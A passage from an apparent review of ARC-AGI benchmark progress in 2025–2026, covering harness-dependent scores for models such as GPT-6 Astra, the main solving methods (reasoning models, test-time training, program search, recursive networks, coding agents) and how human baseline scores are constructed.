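But the main idea behind the Duke harness, letting the model use code to search its own history of moves, proved durable. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in the paper track of ARC Prize 2026 in December with a method that gives a model its complete history and lets it search that history with code.

### The two scores for GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two sets of results for OpenAI's new model on the semi-private games. In the *standard harness*, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The *provider adapter* uses OpenAI's own memory features, which compact long conversations and preserve the model's reasoning state between requests in a form outsiders can't read. TNW points out that any developer can use these features.

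| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

In both harnesses, more reasoning made the runs cheaper because the model needed fewer moves, and each move requires a paid request. All of these runs exceeded the foundation's usual $10,000 limit.

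Memory matters because the levels build on each other. A model that relies on notes has to choose what to write down before it has seen what later levels require. If it leaves out something important, it has to use extra moves to find it again. Ten wasted moves on a level that people complete in 20 reduce the level score from 100% to 44%. The later levels, which depend most on earlier discoveries, also carry the most weight.

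TNW reports that with reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% in the provider adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. With reasoning turned off, the adapter has little or no private reasoning to preserve, so most of the benefit in that run probably came from the way it kept the history of the game. In the 167 cases where Astra solved the same game at the same effort level in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) and were about 3.7 times as fast.

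ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of levels. This figure must refer to the provider adapter, since a system that beat the human baseline that often would score far more than 62.7%. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, attributes the 96% figure to the run at maximum effort and reports that the model made 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. A lead of that size adds little to the RHAE score, because the extra credit stops at a ratio of 1.15.

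People were still more cost-efficient. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game. Human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or at most about $21 a game.

Astra's replays looked very different from those of the spring. The model turned what it observed into compact rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the state of a game and planning moves. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces an example from the game s5i5, in which the model recorded the level, the direction of a hub and the lengths of a mechanism's parts, and listed what each control did. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had usually missed this step. Marcus, who has argued for years that AI systems need symbolic models of this kind, was impressed but considers it an open question how robust the ability is.

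The gap between the harnesses remained in December. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% with the provider adapter, but scored 70.3% with the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% with the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score, at 81.2%. ARC Prize lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7% without naming the harness. This is probably an adapter score, since ARC Prize's figures for the other two models match their adapter scores.

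| Date (2026) | System | Test set | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.5% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.43% |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.18% |
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Semi-private | Standard | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | Standard | 30.2% |
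| 29 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Summer | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Public | Schema | 98.98% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider adapter | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | Standard | 49.8% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | Provider adapter | 97.5% |
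| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | Standard | 81.2% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 70.3% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Provider adapter | 100% |
| 4 December | Tufa Labs, competition winner | Private | Own software, offline | 72.56% |

### The dispute over the harness

When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it planned to give every model the same prompt and no tools, and to keep harness results off the official leaderboard. It wanted to measure how well a model handles something new, without crediting the model for the ingenuity of a harness's designers. It also argued that a truly general system wouldn't need such outside help with each new task.

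TNW takes a similar view of the Astra results. After the launch, the 99.9% score circulated widely, usually next to the 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those scores come from different harnesses, and the comparable figures are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presented the 99.9% as reaching the benchmark's ceiling and quoted a statement that the model now effectively matched people on it. TNW objects that 99.9% is the score of an assembled system, not of the model OpenAI sells. ARC Prize declined to call the result AGI.

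OpenAI argues that the standard conditions are artificial. It trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT works the same way, so a harness that discards the reasoning tests a model in a situation that it wasn't trained for and that few users will encounter. The comparison with people strengthens this argument, because the testers whose moves set the human baseline could remember what they had tried and why, while a model under the standard conditions has to start each turn from its own notes.

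Chollet's response to OpenAI's July results accepted much of this. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but had no objection to general settings that are open to every customer and weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. He said that companies using different settings would create "a potential parity issue", but that he could accept this if they clearly reported the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes both harnesses.

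The results suggest that both the model and the harness contribute to high scores. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra, with much the same harness features, scored 99.9% on the semi-private games. Better memory can't explain that difference, so Astra must be much better at the games. But at maximum effort, changing only the harness raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6%.

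The standard harness also doesn't measure reasoning alone, because scores on it partly reflect how well a model writes notes to itself. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 30 points lower on it than with the adapter, and Gemini 4 Argon about 48 points lower. If Fable 5.2's 97.7% is an adapter score, it dropped only about 16 points and moved from behind GPT-6.2 Astra to ahead of it. Writing useful notes is a real skill, and the standard harness is a reasonable way to compare companies' models under identical conditions. The adapter score is more informative for comparing models with people, because it comes closer to the conditions in which people played. The near-perfect scores with Schema and similar harnesses measure only what a model and a team of engineers can achieve together on games that the engineers were able to study.

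The competition tests such engineering more strictly, because it uses the private games and entries run offline, without access to commercial models. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. In June it had won the first milestone prize with The Duck, which ARC Prize describes as a small open language model that plays by writing and running code. The December result weakens the foundation's early conclusion that engineered systems fail to carry over to new games, because Tufa Labs built its software specifically for the format and it worked on games the team had never seen, with rules that often differed from those of the public games. The $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

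Models using the provider adapter saturated ARC-AGI-3 less than six months after its launch, and the foundation is already developing a successor. With the standard harness, the leading models' scores still differ. Less capable models remain far behind, even when they do well on static grids. In ARC Prize's list for October and November, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, while Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% and 2.6%. The list doesn't show which harness these models used, so limited memory may account for part of the gap.

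## The methods behind the gains: refinements or new principles

Most systems that did well on ARC-AGI in 2025 and 2026 worked by proposing a solution, checking it against some kind of feedback and revising it. Chollet and colleagues call this cycle a *refinement loop* and describe it as the central theme of 2025. The systems differ in what they revise (a written chain of reasoning, a network's parameters, a program or notes about a game) and in how reliable their feedback is.

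### Learning to reason in steps

Reasoning models learn through *reinforcement learning*, which rewards good outcomes instead of giving the model text to imitate. The developer starts with a language model and a large collection of problems whose answers a computer can check, such as math and programming exercises. The model writes several step-by-step solutions to each problem, and a checker marks the final answers. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make solutions like the successful ones more likely and those like the failed ones less likely.

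DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published a widely used version in 2024 that compares each attempt with the average for the same problem. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and the model gets two of eight attempts right. The average is 0.25, so each successful attempt gets a push of +0.75 and each failed one a push of −0.25, before rescaling. If all eight attempts fail, every push is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore builds on solutions the model already finds occasionally, which depend on its earlier training.

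Rewarding only the final answer also means that a chain of reasoning that happens to reach the right grid through the wrong rule gets the same reward as one that finds the right rule.

When a trained model works on a new puzzle, its weights stay fixed and only the text changes. Chollet and colleagues compare the chain of reasoning to a program written in ordinary language. They quote passages where Claude Opus 4.5 found that a candidate broke a requirement of the puzzle and went back to look for others. A longer chain leaves room for more of these checks, though a puzzle may not need them. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

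The weak point is that the model checks its own work. If it misreads a grid while proposing a rule, it may misread the grid the same way while testing the rule. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Opus 4.7 kept acting on wrong theories even when the next level gave it reason to drop them.

### Training on the puzzle itself

*Test-time training* also changes the weights, using the puzzle's demonstration pairs as a tiny training set. The system hides the output of one pair, has the network predict it from the other pairs, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After many rounds, the adapted network answers the real test input. The system then discards the adjustments before starting the next puzzle.

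Three pairs are far too few for ordinary training, so developers create more by rotating or reflecting every grid in the puzzle, or by swapping the colours consistently throughout. This produces hundreds of variants with the same logic. If the puzzle is about keeping the largest shape, for example, the network can't succeed by learning to keep red shapes, because the colours differ between variants. Many systems also generate answers for the test input in several orientations, convert them back to the original orientation, and pick the one to which the network assigns the highest probability overall.

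Chollet and colleagues credit test-time training with the top scores in the 2024 and 2025 competitions. NVARC, the 2025 winner, extended the ARChitects' 2024 entry and pretrained its network on large numbers of artificial puzzles. MindsAI, in third place, combined test-time training with voting over many variants and new kinds of pretraining.

Much of this depends on knowing how grid puzzles work. Turning a grid on its side usually leaves a recognisable version of the same puzzle, but reversing the words of a sentence usually destroys its meaning. A developer would therefore need different variants for a different kind of task. The feedback is also limited, because a network can reproduce two or three examples without finding the rule behind them. A short burst of training also probably adjusts concepts the network already has more easily than it creates new ones.

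### Writing and testing programs

A program allows a stricter check because a computer can run it on the demonstration pairs and compare every cell. In *evolutionary program search*, a language model writes many candidate programs for a puzzle. The system runs them, keeps the most promising and returns them to the model with a list of their mistakes. The model revises them, and the cycle repeats until a program reproduces all the examples or the budget runs out. Berman's *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes using this kind of search in late 2024 to get better answers from a model that struggled with the puzzles on its own.

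Take the invented puzzle in which the largest shape stays. A first candidate might keep the red shape. It reproduces Example 1 exactly but gets 6 of the 20 cells wrong in Example 2, where it keeps two red cells that should disappear and erases four blue ones that should stay. Those errors point towards a program like this:

```
def solve(grid):
    shapes = find_shapes(grid)
    largest = max(shapes, key=number_of_cells)
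    return erase_everything_except(grid, largest)
```

Later systems varied the procedure. Chollet and colleagues describe a 2025 version by Berman that evolves instructions in ordinary language instead of code. Eric Pang's system still wrote programs in Python and built up a library of useful functions. SOAR, by Julien Pourcel and colleagues, trains the language model on its own searches, so that work on one set of puzzles makes the model better at writing and repairing programs for others.

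A program can pass the examples and still be wrong, as the rule about shapes of fewer than three cells showed. A search that tries more programs will find more that fit the examples by coincidence, so it needs a way to choose between programs that fit equally well.

### Choosing the shortest description

One way to choose is the *minimum description length* principle, which prefers the rule that allows the shortest complete account of the examples:

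> total length = length of the rule + length of the corrections needed to reproduce the examples

The two output grids of the invented puzzle have 40 cells in total. Picking one of ten colours takes about 3.3 bits, so storing the grids cell by cell takes about 133 bits. Suppose a simple programming language uses 5 bits per instruction. A four-instruction rule that reproduces both outputs then takes 20 bits and needs no corrections. "Erase every shape of fewer than three cells" must also store the number three, so it would probably take slightly more bits than "keep the largest shape". The principle turns the human preference for natural rules into a calculation, but the result depends on the language. If the designer provides an instruction for "largest", rules that use it become short.

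Case and Danger built AlexNot, their puzzle solver without a neural network, around this idea. It evolves programs, scores them for accuracy and simplicity, and keeps a range of plausible ones instead of only the best. It uses about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per task. A related system, AlexNot-ODE, rediscovered equations in physics, the life sciences and business from short, noisy series of measurements, so the approach has some use beyond grid puzzles.

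*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* describes another system that evolves programs from hand-designed instructions. With up to 64 minutes per task, the system solved 110 of the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. It did worse on ARC-AGI-2, whose longer rules give such a search many more combinations to try.

CompressARC, by Liao and Gu, applies the same principle to a neural network. The network has only 76,000 parameters, starts with random weights and trains on a single puzzle. It learns to rebuild the puzzle's grids from a compact internal code. Training reduces the sum of the information in the code and the errors in the rebuilt grids, and a further penalty keeps the network simple. The test output is missing, so it can't produce an error, and the network fills it in with whatever follows from its short description of the other grids.

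Chollet and colleagues report that CompressARC takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. These scores are low, but the network starts each puzzle with no prior training. Its prior knowledge is built into its design, which treats different colours and orientations alike.

### What the recursion contributed

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, scores higher with a network of 7 million parameters. It works with the puzzle *x*, its current answer *y* and a set of numbers *z* that serves as working memory:

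```
repeat up to 16 times:
    repeat n times:
        update z, using x, y and z
    update y, using y and z
```

The same small network performs every update, which allows a long calculation with few parameters. Training compares the answer with the correct one after each of the 16 rounds, so the network learns to improve a partly wrong answer and doesn't have to produce a perfect one at once.

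Chollet and colleagues group TRM with methods that fit a network using only one task's examples, a description that fits CompressARC better. According to *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), TRM also trains on ConceptARC, a separate collection of similar puzzles, and training runs for 100,000 passes. The paper's simplified version raises TRM's score from 44.6% to 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1, but only from 7.8% to 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. A third variant, URM, has reported scores of 53.8% and 16.0% respectively, but it uses four network blocks instead of two and twice as much training, so it is unclear how much of its lead on ARC-AGI-2 comes from a better design.

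TRM grew out of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Guan Wang and colleagues presented in 2025. HRM's brain-inspired design links a module that updates slowly and handles the overall plan to one that updates quickly and handles details. If this hierarchy had produced the scores, it would have been a good candidate for a new principle.

ARC Prize changed parts of HRM, measured the effect on its score, and published the results on 15 August 2025 in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. An ordinary transformer (the network design behind today's language models) of about the same size did nearly as well as HRM's two-module hierarchy. The outer refinement loop, which feeds the answer back for another round of correction, made a much bigger difference, especially during training. Most of the performance also depended on a form of test-time training that used the demonstration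 pairs of the evaluation tasks themselves.

Later results point the same way. TRM replaced the two modules with a single network and still did well. Vakde then left out the recursion and trained a small transformer from scratch on the public puzzles and the demonstration pairs of the test puzzles. The transformer processes each pair of grids as a sequence of symbols, with a learned label that identifies the puzzle. Its scores are within about a point of TRM's on both benchmarks. This shows that a network can reach TRM's level without recursion, though it is not a controlled test of recursion because the two systems also differ in other ways.

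### Programs that model a game

In 2026, the most successful engineered systems for ARC-AGI-3 were *coding agents*, language models that can write files and run programs as they work. Many of them build an *executable world model*, a program that predicts how a game will respond to each action. Only moves in the real game count toward the ARC-AGI-3 score, so an agent with an accurate world model can simulate thousands of plans without affecting its score.

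Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues used to reach about 99% on the public games, divides the modelling into two problems. The agent first decides what the coloured cells represent, for example that a blue block is the player and that its position matters. It then works out how each action changes those things and writes the rules as a program, such as a rule that one key moves the block a cell to the right unless a wall is in the way.

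Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, describes a similar cycle with the following steps:

1. The agent writes a Python program that models the game.
2. It replays its past moves in the program and compares the predicted screens with the recorded ones.
3. It corrects any mismatch and rewrites special cases as more general rules.
4. It searches for a winning plan in the program, then carries out the plan in the game.
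5. If the real screen differs from the prediction, it stops and revises the program.

Replaying past moves is a strict test, but only of situations the agent has already encountered. A program can reproduce 50 past moves and still omit a rule that first matters on the next level. Requiring exact replay can also lead an agent to spend effort on decorative details that don't affect the game.

Rodionov's follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), tested which parts of this system mattered. It compared four versions of an agent built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The first kept a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain an executable model. The third added instructions to simplify the model, and the fourth added a fixed program structure and exact replay. Each version played the 25 public games once with GPT-5.4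 and once with GPT-5.5, at two levels of reasoning effort.

The version with replay scored highest in all four settings, sometimes narrowly, and used far more computing. Requiring the agent to maintain an executable model helped less, and with GPT-5.5 the agent did better with the written description alone at both levels of effort. Simplification helped in three of the four settings. A stronger model or more reasoning raised every version's score, often by more than the differences between versions.

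The differences between the four versions nearly disappeared with GPT-5.6 Sol. At maximum effort, the agent that kept only a written description completed every public level in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Replay still raised the score and let the agent succeed with less reasoning. The same model had scored 38.3% on these games with OpenAI's two memory settings, so files and the ability to run code seem to have made a large difference even without a permanent simulator. Rodionov's comparison doesn't show how a model would do without code, because all four versions could run short Python scripts. Each version also played each game only once, so some of the small differences may be chance. Sol was also released after the public games.

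The competition entry described in Frieder's *No Silver Bullets* has many parts. On ARC-AGI-2, one agent inspects the programs the others have written and revises the answers. On ARC-AGI-3, an agent tests ideas about the rules with short batches of moves. It saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files, which it can still read once the earlier conversation no longer fits in the model's memory. The team didn't train any weights on the test games, so whatever the system learned about a game was in its files or in the recent conversation.

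The team also did a great deal of work to fit the model onto the contest's hardware. They removed parts of the network, stored many of the remaining weights in three bits each and trained the reduced model to imitate the original. To speed up the large model, they had a smaller one draft text for it to confirm. They also used records of the agents' work for reinforcement learning. The best submission scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3.

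The most capable commercial models write symbolic descriptions without a harness that prompts them to. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 translated ARC-AGI-3 tasks into algebraic notation and wrote its own equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's researchers had not seen a model do before. The shorthand that ARC Prize observed in GPT-6 Astra's replays resembles part of what Schema prompts models to write, but the shorthand is text that the model has to interpret, while Schema's programs run on a computer and can be checked exactly.

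### What would count as fundamental

People who disagree about whether these methods are fundamental advances often use different standards. They may expect a new principle, a method that transfers to new kinds of task without special preparation, or a large improvement in learning from few examples. The table shows whether the methods above meet each standard.

| Method | New principle | Transfer without task-specific work | Learning from few examples |
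|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning of reasoning | Mostly known parts, combined at a new scale | Strong across mathematics, programming and puzzles | Good on a new puzzle, after enormous training |
| Test-time training | Ordinary training, applied to each puzzle | Limited, since the variants suit grids | Helps a network that already has the right concepts |
| Evolutionary program search | Old search method with a language model as the programmer | Works where a program can be tested on examples | Depends on the language model |
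| AlexNot | Old principles in a new combination | Some, with new building blocks | Good, with many concepts written in by hand |
| CompressARC | Old principle, applied in a new way | Not shown | Very good, but with low scores |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Refinement loop inside a small network | Needs new training for each kind of puzzle | Moderate |
| Coding agents | Known methods of modelling and planning | Good across unfamiliar games | Good on a new game, after enormous training |

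None of the methods meets all three standards. The change after 2024 was in the quality of the proposals. Programmers were using loops of proposing and testing long before language models, and brute-force search on ARC-AGI-1 already had exact feedback. ARC Prize says that "refinement is intelligence", which would make the loop itself the important principle, but a loop achieves little if the proposals are poor.

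### The case for chains of reasoning

Chollet and colleagues consider the invention and scaling of chains of reasoning comparable to that of the transformer. The timing supports this view, because the years of slow progress on ARC-AGI-1 ended soon after reasoning models appeared. Reasoning systems also made gains well beyond grid puzzles, achieving gold-medal results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and solving every problem at that year's university programming world finals.

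The transformer combined known parts, including the attention mechanism that lets a network relate distant words, and few people would deny that it was a fundamental advance. Reasoning models such as o1 also combined existing techniques, reinforcement learning and step-by-step prompting. By the standard of transfer, they are the strongest candidate for a fundamental advance among the methods here.

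Chollet and colleagues raise the main objection in the same report. They argue that reasoning systems reliably automate a field only if their training data covers it well and its tasks provide feedback that a computer can verify. They think people depend less on such coverage, and that AI therefore still needs new ideas for separating reasoning from knowledge.

ARC-AGI-3 seemed to support this objection in March 2026, when the leading models scored below 1% on unfamiliar games. It no longer clearly does, because six months later GPT-6 Astra played nearly all the hidden games at the human standard. OpenAI may have trained the model on many invented games, in which case better coverage would explain part of the gain. Even so, the models' success shows that any limit set by coverage is much further off than it looked in January.

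### The case for engineering

The best evidence for the engineering view comes from the 2026 competition, where Frieder's team combined known techniques on modest hardware and scored close to the leading commercial models. The HRM analysis also supports this view, because an apparently new architecture turned out to owe its success mostly to ordinary components.

Tufa Labs succeeded with a deliberately simple ARC-AGI-3 agent, The Duck. It ran an open model with 27 billion parameters and dropped the oldest messages when the conversation grew too long. ARC Prize reports that the team credited its progress to better base models and the ability to process images, and found that hand-crafted tools made the results worse. In Rodionov's experiments, a stronger model also produced larger gains than most changes to the agent.

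These findings weaken the view that the gains came purely from engineering. A team that switches to a better base model benefits from whatever made that model better, including any advance in how its developer trained it. Known methods can explain how an entrant got from 24% to 91% without explaining how the underlying models became capable enough for those methods to work.

### The case for combining networks and symbols

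Case and Danger describe symbolic systems as rigorous but inflexible, and neural networks as flexible but less rigorous. A network can suggest what matters in a puzzle, and a program can then apply the rule exactly and show where the rule fails. Schema and Rodionov's agents divide the work this way. The shorthand Astra wrote strengthens the argument, because a model trained mainly on language arrived at symbolic rules without a designer requiring them. Faisal likewise attributes the gains of 2026 partly to symbolic reasoning.

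Case and Danger's combination of AlexNot with the neural system NVARC provides a more direct test. NVARC alone scored 24.03% and AlexNot alone scored 13.33%, while the two together scored 31.53%. If AlexNot solved only puzzles that NVARC could also solve, the combination should have stayed at about 24%. If their successes were unrelated, a perfect combination would have reached about 34%. The actual score is much closer to 34%, which suggests that the two methods solve largely different puzzles. The comparison is rough because the figures come from three different sets of tasks.

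The evidence is weaker for any particular hybrid design. Systems that rely on hand-written symbolic knowledge remain far below the best scores, and in the leading systems a neural network writes the symbols and determines when they change. An agent with GPT-5.5 also did better when it could keep its theory in prose than when it had to maintain a simulator. Symbolic descriptions are clearly useful for these tasks, but the strongest results of 2026 favour leaving more of the symbolic part to a well-trained network instead of having engineers build it.

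### The case that learning from few examples remains unsolved

Vakde calls sample efficiency, the ability to learn from little data, the most important problem in AI. On this view, scores above 90% are weak evidence of progress on the problem, because language models and systems trained on artificial puzzles learn from so many examples. Networks trained from scratch on about a thousand public puzzles do much worse, solving roughly half of ARC-AGI-1 and between 7% and 16% of ARC-AGI-2. The best from-scratch result of 2026 is still 60 points below GPT-6.2's.

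Comparing people with a network that starts with random weights seems unfair to the network, though, because people come to the puzzles with years of visual experience and whatever evolution built into the brain. Chollet's definition would allow for both if we could measure them.

The best models already learn new games efficiently. GPT-6 Astra, for example, usually needed fewer moves than people did. But it acquired that ability from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and no method tested so far has produced a comparable system from a human amount of experience.

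## How the human comparison score is made

A claim that a model has reached human level depends on whose performance counts as human level. Published comparisons use the phrase for several different things:

- the average score of everyone who tried the tasks
- the result of the median person, who beats half of the group
- the score of the best individual
- the share of tasks that at least one person, or at least two, could solve
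- the performance of trained experts

A single paper can use more than one of these baselines. *VISTA* (2026), which describes a harness for visual puzzles and games, compares its system with the median score of paid online players on the AI GameStore benchmark. On BabyVision, it uses the average accuracy of 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree. The ARC-AGI benchmarks have used every baseline in the list except the last. None of the main ARC studies recruited experts, although some tests of software work compare models with experienced professionals.

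### How an average of 60% becomes 100%

When ARC Prize (2025) launched ARC-AGI-2, it listed two human scores for it, 100% for "at least 2 humans" and 60% for the average. The two are compatible. Suppose ten people try a task, and each has a 60% chance of solving it, independently of the others:

> chance that nobody solves it = 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001
>
> chance that exactly one person solves it = 10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹ ≈ 0.0016
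>
> chance that at least two people solve it = 1 − 0.0001 − 0.0016 ≈ 0.998

If ten people attempt each of 120 such tasks, there is an 82% chance that every task will have at least two solvers, although each person would fail 48 of the tasks on average. For a single task, the chance that at least two people succeed is 99.8% with ten people, 91% with five and 36% with two. Testers can therefore raise this kind of human score by recruiting more people per task.

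Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes the gap smaller but doesn't remove it. *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of abstraction and analogy, collected 1,659 answers from 80 undergraduates. It reports average scores of 68.96% and 58.35%. The same answers give 96% and 93.5% if the score is instead the share of tasks that at least two students solved.

Pooling results also raises the scores of computer programs. Chollet and colleagues report that the best entry in the 2020 ARC-AGI-1 contest solved about 20% of the hidden tasks, while 49% of the tasks were solved by at least one team. A fair comparison would set pooled people against pooled systems, or one person against one system.

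### Crowd workers on ARC-AGI-1

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) is the largest human study of ARC-AGI-1. It covered all 800 public tasks and tested 1,729 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Most participants received five random tasks, with three attempts at each and no time limit. They earned $10, plus $1 if they solved one randomly chosen task and described the solution adequately. On average, ten to twelve people tried each task.

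Participants solved an average of 76.2% of the 400 training tasks and 64.2% of the 400 harder evaluation tasks. The evaluation average was 60.2% with two attempts, the number AI systems now get, and 47.8% with one. At least one person solved 790 of the 800 tasks within three attempts.

Individual results varied widely around these averages. About a third of the participants solved every evaluation task they tried, and a sixth solved none. A quarter of those assigned evaluation tasks left before finishing all five. LeGris and colleagues estimated how much the missing results could change the three-attempt average. It would be 55.9% if the people who left had failed all their remaining tasks, and 68.9% if they had solved them all.

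In its 2025 table, ARC Prize lists the average human score on ARC-AGI-1 as 64.2% and says that all scores allow two attempts. But the average was 64.2% with three attempts and 60.2% with two. The origin of the table's 98% score for the human panel is unclear. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* interprets it as the score of the better of the two people who tested the private tasks. ARC Prize says it comes from the public tasks, where LeGris and colleagues found that 97.8% of tasks were solved by at least one person within two attempts. The number is nearly the same either way, but the first explanation makes it one strong solver's score, while the second makes it the pooled result of about ten people.

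### Paid testers on ARC-AGI-2

For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation ran its own tests in San Diego between November 2024 and May 2025. According to Chollet and colleagues, 407 people came to 90-minute sessions and made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test inputs, some from tasks that the designers later dropped. Each person received $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for each task solved.

Several average scores have been reported. People solved 62% of everything they attempted. Chollet and colleagues also give 66% when they count by test input and 75% when they count by task, and the launch table lists 60%. The most relevant average would cover only the semi-private tasks, since the models' scores come from those. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates from a chart in the paper that about 4.8 people solved each semi-private task, out of nine or ten who tried it, which gives an average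 of 53% at most. The same post suggests that the 75% mostly reflects the easier public training tasks.

The 100% figure results from how the designers chose the tasks. They kept a task only if at least two people solved one or more of its test inputs within two attempts. Chollet and colleagues set the rejected tasks aside as possible material for a harder benchmark. They also had two outside testers complete every task in the final evaluation sets. This shows that the tasks are solvable, but it doesn't mean a typical person can solve them all.

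Selecting tasks this way also makes them look easier than they are. Suppose only one person in ten can solve a task. With ten testers, there is a 26% chance that two or more will solve it and it will enter the benchmark. Its measured success rate will then be at least 20%, twice the true rate. A new group of people would probably score somewhat lower on the retained tasks than the original testers did.

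The pay may have had the opposite effect. A tester trying to earn the most in 90 minutes had reason to skip hard tasks and look for easy ones. Chollet and colleagues counted any view longer than five seconds as an attempt, so skipping a task after that lowered the average just as a serious failure did. The testers might have scored higher if they had been paid to work through a fixed set of tasks. It is hard to say which of the two biases is larger.

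Ambiguous tasks may also have lowered the average, even with two attempts allowed. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* suggests that ambiguity was a common problem and predicts that no score would ever exceed 95%. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8%, so the intended answer to nearly every task can be found in two guesses. People probably failed those tasks more because of difficulty or lack of effort, unless the models had learned the designers' habits from similar puzzles.

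### First-time players on ARC-AGI-3

Human testing for ARC-AGI-3 took place several times a week at a centre in San Francisco. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, from which the ARC Prize Foundation chose 135. The foundation's article on the study gives the number of participants as 458. They were members of the public, and nobody told them the games were related to AI. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, and participants received a small bonus for each game they completed. Supervisors asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game and stopped them after 30.

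No one played the same game twice, because the score is meant to measure how quickly a person learns a game. ARC Prize also collected results from people who played online, but did not use them for scoring because some players might have practised anonymously before logging in.

A game qualified if at least two people completed all its levels, so "humans solve 100%" again means that somebody solved each game. ARC Prize lists 342 recorded plays of the 25 public games, and the player finished the game in only 145 of them, or 42%. All ten players finished r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35 and two of 12 finished sp80. The hidden games are harder, so their completion rate is probably lower.

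These numbers also affect the human baseline for moves, which leaves out anyone who didn't complete the level. In 15 of the 25 public games, fewer than half of the players finished, so the median player among everyone who tried didn't reach the end. Only two of the 14 players completed the last level of bp35, and the baseline there is the slower player's move count. That level also has the greatest weight in the game's score.

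Many of the players who failed had stopped early. Unsuccessful attempts that ended within 20 minutes had a median length of 4.7 minutes, compared with 8.1 minutes for all successful attempts. The foundation had already excluded people who rushed through the games with little effort. A larger reward for finishing might have led more people to complete each game. This would raise the average score, but it could make the baseline easier for a system to match if the additional finishers needed more moves.

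A later study shows how much the procedure matters. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played the public games. Participants joined online and first had to complete a practice game within ten minutes. They then had up to an hour for each game, and the researchers told them that detailed explanations mattered more than speed. The researchers kept only completed games, which left 144 plays by 64 people. A completion rate calculated from this dataset would therefore be 100%, compared with 42% in ARC Prize's data. The players averaged about 950 moves per game, but this would be a poor baseline for efficiency because they weren't asked to save moves.

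### Samples, practice and pictures

None of these groups is a random sample of the population. The San Diego and San Francisco testers lived nearby and could spare an afternoon or a morning, and ARC Prize describes its ARC-AGI-3 testers as a "small uncontrolled panel". Chollet and colleagues found no clear link between success on ARC-AGI-2 and occupation, programming experience or mathematical background. This makes the sampling less worrying, but the testers could still differ from the population in traits the researchers did not record.

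People also get practice during a session. The average ARC-AGI-2 tester attempted 33 test inputs, so they knew the format well by the end. A model may have had far more practice in training. The human baseline measures only how people perform on tasks they haven't seen before and does not adjust for either kind of practice.

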